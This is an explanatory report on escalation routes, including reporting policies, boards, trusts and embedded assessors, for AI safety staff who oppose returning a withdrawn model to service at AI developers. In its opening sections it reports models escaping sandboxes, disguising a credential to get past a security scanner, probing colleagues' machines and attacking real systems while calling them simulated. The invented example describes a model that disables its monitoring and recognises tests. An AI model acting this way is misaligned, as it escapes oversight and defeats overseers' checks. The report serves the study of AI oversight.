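# Escalation routes for AI safety staff who oppose a model's return to service

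## What it means to oppose a model's return to service

AI developers sometimes withdraw, pause or restrict a model because of something it did. They cut off employees' access, stop a training run or delay a release, and then work on the model and the controls around it. The model returns to service when the developer decides to use or release it again, inside or outside the company.

The people who tested a model may have no say in the decision to return it to service, and some of them may think that decision is wrong. An employee in that position needs an escalation route, which is a way for someone already overruled to take an objection to a person or body with more authority. Company policies create some of these routes and statutes create others. It is easy to establish that the routes exist, but much less clear whether any of them realistically leads to someone who can stop the return.

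### Withdrawal for behaviour

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one withdrawal. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the sealed computing environment meant to keep it off the internet) and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments, rejoined them when it used the credential, and wrote openly that it was doing this to get round the scanner.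 OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access.

Developers can set behavioural red lines, which name in advance the conduct that should end a model's use, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. Their published safety frameworks, which set rules for assessing and managing severe risks, focus more on capability. The "High" and "Critical" thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concern what a model is able to do, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds don't depend on a model's conduct, so a model could lie to its overseers without coming near one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rolled back a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability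 to control it.

In August, OpenAI adopted something close to a red line on conduct, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The post sets out no matching rule for resuming. After the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the company went through its halted workloads one at a time and decided whether each could safely resume. The standard for resuming is therefore mostly a matter of judgement, so a tester and an approver can disagree about whether it has been met.

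### Pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, where the model trains and runs inside sandboxes; internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work; and external deployment to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A withdrawn model could return to any of these stages, though the best-documented returns of 2026 were all to internal use or training.

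Before OpenAI returned the long-running model to limited internal use, it wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews each whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In July, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

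The other restarts were of reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and held its largest planned run for longer. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold then. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review.

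There was at least one more restart in the autumn. On 20 September, a date given in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a network configuration flaw and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its own containment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

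At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and said no particular safety risk had prompted it.

### Why testers and approvers disagree

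The case for returning a model to service is serious. Tests cannot anticipate everything, so limited use under close monitoring is a way to learn what the model does. OpenAI found the long-running model's problems this way. A pause also delays some safety research, which is probably why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment workloads to the new secure environments first. Finally, a tester whose job is to make a model misbehave sees a concentrated sample of its worst conduct, which may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

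The tester, however, knows how the reassuring evidence was produced. In one of the misses that OpenAI accepted as low-severity, the model logged into other live machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried, without success, to enter colleagues' machines, with no good reason to do either. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Low severity fairly describes what happened in these cases, but someone who cares about what the model was disposed to do could grade them quite differently, since the timeout was luck. OpenAI also notes that the replays do not always reproduce the original bad action, so a clean replay is weaker evidence than it looks.

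A more basic worry is that a better test score may not mean that a model is safer. Anthropic built a simulation of the worst of its own incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on the real internet. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This may well be progress, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to the real world. The newer models might hold back if the stakes were real, but Mythos 5 also kept saying it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

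The added safeguards are open to a similar doubt. Anthropic's new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its tests, but some of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. That evidence concerns environments, not models, but it shows that a busy reviewer can dismiss a real warning.

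Delay also mainly burdens the people who approve a model's return. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought great cost and delay to its research, and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the important question is whether laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view and saw no assurance that they would. An approver who says yes is not necessarily acting in bad faith, since approver and tester can weigh the same 30% against different things.

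At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A tester's findings may shape the recommendation, but the framework's summary of who decides gives testers no vote.

### A thin public record

The companies' own accounts of these restarts, from July to the start of September, mention no employee who objected. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a company has little reason to publish an internal objection. Any documented case of safety staff formally opposing a model's return is not well known. The public record is mostly about security failures and whether to release a model for the first time. For example, OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported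 in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

The nearest thing to open dissent appears in a report by Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. They described arguments inside both companies over whether future models should stay internal and whether training should continue at all, according to the summary in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These arguments were about first release and further training rather than a return to service, and the employees were talking to a reporter. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This supports treating a return to internal use as a decision worth contesting, even when no customer will use the model.

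### An invented example

In a fictional case, an evaluator in California works on the safety staff of a large AI developer. The company has withdrawn a model because it disabled its own monitoring during ordinary internal use. Engineers retrain the model, and the share of test runs in which it disables monitoring falls from 4% to 0.5%. The evaluator suspects that the model has learned to recognise the tests. She says so, but the officer responsible for the decision approves the model's return to service.

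Her suspicion is consistent with the numbers. Suppose that retraining left the underlying tendency at 4%, and that the model used to recognise none of the tests but now recognises a share *r* of them and behaves well whenever it does. The measured rate is then 4% × (1 − *r*), which is 0.5% when *r* is 87.5%. A model that recognises seven tests in eight would therefore get the same score as one that had become eight times safer, and running the same tests more often would not distinguish them. She would need different evidence, such as whether the rate changes when the original incidents are replayed or when the tests are edited to look more or less like real work. The officer may reply that monitored internal use will settle the matter faster than another month of testing. He could be right, but this model used to switch off the monitoring.

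The case comes in two versions:

- **Version A.** The company followed the procedure in its safety framework. Someone wrote the required risk assessment, the officer read it along with the evaluator's objection, and he decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.
- **Version B.** The officer approved the return without the written risk assessment that the framework requires.

The missing document is like the written reports described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which cover a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews these reports before it recommends whether to deploy the model. In version B the evaluator can make a noncompliance report, a formal complaint that the company has broken its own safety framework. In version A she can only disagree with a judgement that the framework allows. The model and the danger are the same in both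 versions, but version B is far easier to prove because anyone can check whether a document exists, whereas it takes expertise and access to assess her actual worry that the test results are misleading.

### The routes, from nearest to farthest

The evaluator could take her objection to any of these, listed in order of distance from the decision:

1. her manager, and through the manager the officer who approved the return;
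2. the company's reporting channel for safety concerns;
3. the board of directors or one of its committees;
4. a state or federal authority, such as those that receive reports under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI;
5. the legislature, where some members are already asking to hear from people like her (after the Axios report Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote that Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*);
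6. the press.

The people at the top of the escalation list understand the model and can act the same day, but they include the person who has just overruled the objecting employee. People further down are more independent of the company but know less about the model, and it becomes doubtful that they could order a halt.

Short pauses also make the distant routes harder to use. The autumn pause at OpenAI lasted 11 days and the summer one about two weeks, so an objection to a restart may have only days to reach its recipient. Outsiders tend to learn of restarts afterwards. OpenAI reported the return of its long-running model several weeks after it began, and the restart of its largest training run four days afterwards. It resumed training on 1 October and gave its account on 23 October, a date reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).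 The day before that account, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a separate review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified the fixes. An authority that relied on published accounts would have learned of each of these restarts too late to prevent it.

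## Company channels for reporting a breach of safety policy

An evaluator who has failed to persuade her manager and the approving officer will probably turn next to the company's reporting channel. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the rules for theirs, and the rules differ in a way that matters to someone who thinks a decision was wrong but can't show that anyone broke a rule in making it.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

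In December 2025, Anthropic published a reporting policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Other misconduct, including other violations of law, falls under internal policies that Anthropic had not made public, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The Initiative is a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

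The December text covered employees and board members, and apparently outside research partners and evaluators too, though AIWI wanted to clarify how far that went. Staff could report by email or through an anonymous hotline that uses a tool called NAVEX. Reports went to the RSO, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they were about the RSO's behaviour. Anthropic said it considered these internal reports legally protected from retaliation, but AIWI couldn't tell which law it meant. The policy also protects employees who refuse work they believe would breach the RSP.

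Anthropic revised the policy internally in February 2026, when it rewrote the RSP, and posted the new text on 24 March. According to Anthropic's update log (2026), the revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. An informal question suits someone who is unsure of the rules, but it doesn't count as a report or oblige Anthropic to investigate.

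The governance section of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the company's latest commitments on reporting breaches. Staff can choose who receives a report, and their options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, though not necessarily one from outside management. Anthropic must then investigate promptly, document its findings and take proportionate corrective action if the report is substantiated. The board hears about all reports quarterly, and promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

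"Potential" noncompliance is enough to get an investigation, which is a fairly low bar. It is harder to have a complaint of the right kind. The RSO approves deployment decisions, makes judgement calls about what the policy means, and receives reports of breaches. An employee can report to someone other than the RSO, but the RSO's interpretation of the policy is harder to avoid.

### Versions A and B at Anthropic

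Suppose the evaluator from the invented example works at Anthropic, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) overruled her. In version A she has no breach to report, because the Responsible Scaling Policy gives the chief executive and the RSO the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy based on it.

She could recast her worry as a breach. In the RSP, Anthropic commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and she might argue that anyone who dismissed test recognition had not done so. An executive outside the RSO's reporting line might even agree with her. But the RSO decides what phrases like "significant effort" mean, so her complaint would lead back to the original disagreement. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the RSP, but this wouldn't help her either, because the review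 covers procedure and not whether the decisions were good.

Staff who disagree with a decision but aren't alleging a breach have two other channels. Anthropic lists a general forum for safety concerns among its staff channels, alongside one for emergency alerts. The RSP also provides for internal feedback on each Risk Report, the assessment of its models' dangers that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and the RSO see the feedback before they approve the report, then pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An objection written as feedback would therefore reach both bodies even if no one had broken a rule, which the noncompliance channel can't offer her in version A. However, her model might return to service months before the next report, and the board would see her comments only after the report was approved. She might also be commenting on an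 incomplete document, because since July Anthropic has only had to show the fully unredacted report to 200 or more employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance received it.

Version B, where the required risk assessment is missing, fits the noncompliance channel well. The evaluator's report would concern the RSO's own conduct, so a board member would receive it. It is less clear what she would gain, because the RSP sets no deadline for the investigation and doesn't suspend the decision while it runs. The model could be back in use throughout. The obvious corrective action is to produce the missing assessment. The RSO could commission it, read it and approve the return again, which would leave the evaluator in version A.

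Anthropic's actual rules also might not require a document before the model returns. Apart from its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, the analysis is due within 30 days of that decision. A retrained model going back to employees may meet neither condition. The evaluator's best argument would be that the RSO must base his approvals on risk assessments and had none for the retrained model. The RSO could answer that the last Risk Report was enough.

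A missing safeguard is no easier to report as a breach. Suppose the last Risk Report described a monitor, and the model has returned to service without it. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices consistent with what it described or to track and report noteworthy deviations, usually in a later report. It could therefore run the model without the monitor and still comply, provided it disclosed this in due course and had made a strong attempt to keep any lasting change from significantly raising the risk.

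### What the end of the pause pledge changed

Employees used to have a stronger basis for complaints about substance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. An employee who thought the measures inadequate could at least allege that deploying the model broke this commitment.

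Version 3, of February 2026, moved the demanding standards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. A separate list sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. For models that might sabotage the work entrusted to them, Anthropic plans to describe in Risk Reports what the models can do, how they tend to behave, how it monitors them and how large the overall risk is. The corresponding industry recommendation is to make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which is the same concern the evaluator has. Under version 3, she can report Anthropic for failing to describe the risk,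 but probably not for taking that risk.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

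Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. A model can switch off its own monitoring long before it can do either. An ordinary employee would also struggle to show what competitors are about to build.

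Critics of the rewrite object that people had understood the old pledge as a promise, not as one that would hold only until Anthropic publicly changed its mind. Defenders answer that amending a policy is different from violating it, and they are right about what an employee can report. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and a change made this way is not noncompliance. But the people whose decisions the policy constrains can therefore propose to loosen it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) had already made a related criticism, warning that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards slide across the whole industry. Under its benchmark, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, a developer should commit to pausing when it can't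 achieve the required controls.

Version 3 did add some requirements whose breach an employee could report. For example, if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Going ahead without both approvals would be a clear breach.

How much was lost depends on how well the old pledge would have worked, and I'm inclined to think that people overrate it.

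It applied only to models capable of catastrophic harm, and Anthropic itself judged which models those were and what risk was acceptable. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold that required a full written case on the risks of misaligned goals. It admitted that this determination relied more on subjective assessment than it would like. An employee who disagreed would have been in version A under the old policy too.

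Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of its framework that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and in November it decided to hold back new models. But when a company withdraws a model by choice, its framework may contain no conditions for ending the withdrawal, in which case returning the model early would not breach the framework.

### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI accepts disagreements but handles them more lightly than misconduct. It first published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), that version covered contractors as well as employees and offered an anonymous channel, but gave the legal team a large role and left unclear what would trigger an independent investigation. The 13-page replacement, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), separates "Misconduct"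 from "AI Safety Concerns".

OpenAI formally investigates misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge each report within two business days, checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, conducts interviews, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days.

An AI safety concern can be any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI prefers staff to raise these concerns in ordinary working discussions, because evaluating them takes a lot of context, but anyone can escalate one to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance then works with subject-matter experts to review whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. The policy says explicitly that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the decision is being made or was made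 properly in this sense, or pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In version A, the evaluator could get a review at OpenAI that she couldn't demand through Anthropic's noncompliance channel. Her challenge would probably fail, because the approving officer had the authority and had read her objection, and the policy states that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Her best chance is to argue that the officer lacked sufficient information, by naming a test that would distinguish a safer model from one that recognises when it is being tested and showing that nobody ran it. Compliance could send that argument as far as the board committee, but she couldn't send it there herself through this process. AIWI found no appeal for a reporter who disagrees with the outcome.

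Version B is awkward to report at OpenAI. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of an AI safety concern, which gets the lighter review. Under misconduct, it lists violations of law and *intentional* violations of OpenAI's policies on safe development. So if the officer forgot the required assessment, the evaluator may get only a review. To get an investigation, she may have to suggest that he skipped it on purpose, which is harder to show than that the assessment is missing. She might avoid this problem by pointing to the law. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its safety framework under SB 53, so if the missing assessment also breached that framework, she could report a possible violation of law.

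The 30-day update falls under the misconduct procedure. OpenAI promises to consider safety concerns in a timely way but sets no deadline. Even a 30-day deadline would have been too slow for its summer and autumn pauses.

OpenAI's policy gives staff more freedom to report outside the company. They may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first, and the policy refers them to the California Attorney General's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues as well as for breaches of the state's AI law. Staff have less freedom to speak to the press. OpenAI (2026) notes in its introduction to the policy that confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. Anthropic commits in the RSP not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly,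 but this commitment doesn't release them from confidentiality.

### How the channels compare, and who publishes nothing

AIWI started the Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. It asks AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies so that outsiders can evaluate them. By December, OpenAI had published its policy and Anthropic had published part of its own. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments, and AIWI still listed the first three as unpublished in January 2026. AIWI did not include Microsoft in its count of six companies.

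AIWI graded OpenAI's policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. It judged that the 2026 version significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it called critical. It praised the separate category for AI safety concerns and the larger role of Compliance. Its remaining concerns included the lack of an appeal, and it still couldn't tell how independent Compliance is of executives or whether the promise not to retaliate is legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require. The assessment was preliminary and based on the policy's text. AIWI had discussed its earlier findings with OpenAI, which said it was already revising the policy at the time.

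The broader comparison by Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero and Microsoft got 25% for mentioning a similar role without details. These scores predate version 3 of the RSP and measure what companies promise rather than what they do. In most of the frameworks, it was unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it, so an employee such as the evaluator can't easily escalate past that person.

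Nobody outside the companies can say how well any of these channels work, because the companies don't publish regular figures on their use. AIWI distinguishes publishing a policy from publishing results, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. As of December 2025, it knew of no AI company that had published results. Anthropic had shared some usage information informally, in a review of its RSP with METR, and has committed to monitoring its system. Its quarterly board updates presumably contain at least some of these numbers, so publishing a redacted version would take little extra work.

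### OpenAI's embedded assessors

A newer possibility is for staff to talk to outside evaluators who have access inside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They would have access to model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and could hold discussions with the researchers responsible, according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

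An employee with an objection needs to be able to speak to the four assessors. Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, they must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Transluce may speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article from a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

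Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports limits on what Apollo and Transluce can publish about OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding, but not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Transluce can't share results about internal-only models with the public, and this restriction would cover a model that OpenAI returned to internal use only.

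If the evaluator is on the approved list, telling Apollo that the tests behind a return to service are misleading could work fairly well, because Apollo could try to reproduce her technical claim with its own tests. Apollo is assessing whether models covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. A claim that an officer skipped a required document is less promising, since it rests on internal records that Apollo might never see. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will examine the quality of its alignment tests, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

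Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden and retreats from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may make remaining staff cautious about what they tell an assessor.

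OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that assessors have a process for obtaining statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Both options soften the restrictions, but assessors still have to go through OpenAI. The published terms also don't let an assessor halt a model's return. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and then publish two reports. By then, a model that returned to service in the first week would have been running for more than three months.

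## Access to the board of directors

None of the channels described so far can overrule the chief executive. The board can, because it hires and dismisses him, but access to the board varies. Some boards only receive summaries of complaints that management has already handled, while others let employees contact a director directly. A board may also have the power to stop a deployment whether or not it hears from staff who oppose it. The evaluator needs direct access, within days, to a board that can stop the model.

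### What reaches Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's board mostly receives quarterly summaries of noncompliance reports, and SB 53 requires something similar of every large developer. The directors hear sooner only about substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk. If the investigator rejects a complaint or is still working on it, the directors may not read about it for three months. Pauses can be much shorter, and an 11-day pause like OpenAI's in the autumn has about a one in eight chance of containing a quarterly update if it starts at a random point in a 91-day cycle.

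Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a noncompliance report is certain to reach a director only if it concerns the RSO's own conduct. In the December 2025 version of the reporting rules, such reports went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and is the sister of Dario Amodei, who shares the final decision on deployment with the RSO. She might handle a complaint fairly, but an employee who wanted a director less closely connected to the decision would probably prefer Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, whom The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies as the lead independent director. The RSP would allow Anthropic to have him receive these reports instead.

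The board has to approve in advance only changes to the RSP and, jointly with the Trust, any Risk Report that relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* described the joint approval as applying whenever the decision rests partly on such a comparison. Under version 3.4, if the decision rests partly on the comparison, Anthropic has to write an additional analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing, but the board and the Trust have to approve only if the comparison plays a major role. Because the RSO interprets the policy, the decision about whether approval is required may fall to the same people who would have to seek it.

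For every other Risk Report, the chief executive and the RSO decide first and inform the board and the Trust afterwards. If Anthropic starts using a model internally between two reports, the board and the Trust can take longer to learn of that decision. The next report must discuss how Anthropic made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable, but only if the model is risky enough to fall within the report's scope.

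Under Delaware law, the board directs the company's affairs, so it could order the chief executive to keep a model offline whatever the RSP provides. But it would have to learn of the model's return to service in time and act without a procedure designed for the purpose.

### The Trust and the stock listing

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from the board and has seats for five trustees. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that they include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of Bernanke's appointment (Anthropic (2026)), so they have no shares that would lose value if a model stayed offline.

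Version 3.2 of the RSP, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust some powers of inquiry. According to Anthropic's update log, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and is entitled to regular briefings. Anthropic commits to carrying out any review the Trust requests, of a whole report or of particular sections, in public or in private. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and need to know how evaluations for dangerous capabilities can mislead, which is the evaluator's subject.

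This would be a good way to test her argument, but it is slow. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The RSP doesn't suspend deployment in the meantime. The review also examines a Risk Report, and there may be none covering the model's return if it happens between reports. At best, the Trust could order a review of the last report's claims about monitoring or test recognition. The RSP has no procedure for staff to write to the trustees, apart from the internal feedback on Risk Reports.

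Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and the Trust kept its main power. It elects four of the board's seven directors, a right it has held since February, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. The founders gained more from the listing. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a new Class F share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to choose the other three directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share. The seven include Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who was the RSO in December 2025.

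The Trust's majority is also weaker than four seats out of seven suggests. It can fill three of its seats freely, but appointing or removing the fourth director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. In early October the fourth seat was vacant, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, according to the pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Directors need not vote in blocs, but if the three elected by the Trust had voted then to reverse one of Dario Amodei's deployment decisions and the other three had voted against, Amodei would have had the casting vote on his own decision.

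Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees are to hold a separate class of shares with votes on limited matters. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public in early October, so outsiders had trouble working out how anyone could dissolve the Trust. Mowshowitz also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

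Even at full strength, the Trust could stop a model only indirectly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. It can only replace directors, who could then give him orders. Over months and years, directors who know that the Trust can remove them may take its concerns seriously, but this won't help with a model that returns to service within days.

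Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Directors could therefore defend a vote to keep a profitable model offline if shareholders objected, though they could probably defend a vote to bring it back as well. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the structure gives the company wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

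### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with explicit power to stop a release. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, it made the committee independent of management, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and said that the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

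The committee is separate from the internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members management appoints. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides what to do with the group's advice, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The committee oversees them and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board can reverse. A tester's objection would normally pass through the advisory group and management before any director saw it, and either could conclude that it had been dealt with.

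OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained firmer authority in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI agreed terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to be satisfied with the plan. The committee remains part of the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the nonprofit's board but can attend the company's board meetings only as an observer. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

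These terms suit version A of the evaluator's case unusually well because the committee can halt a release that the framework allows. The directors are also not allowed to consider profit on such a question, so she wouldn't have to convince them that her concern justified the financial cost.

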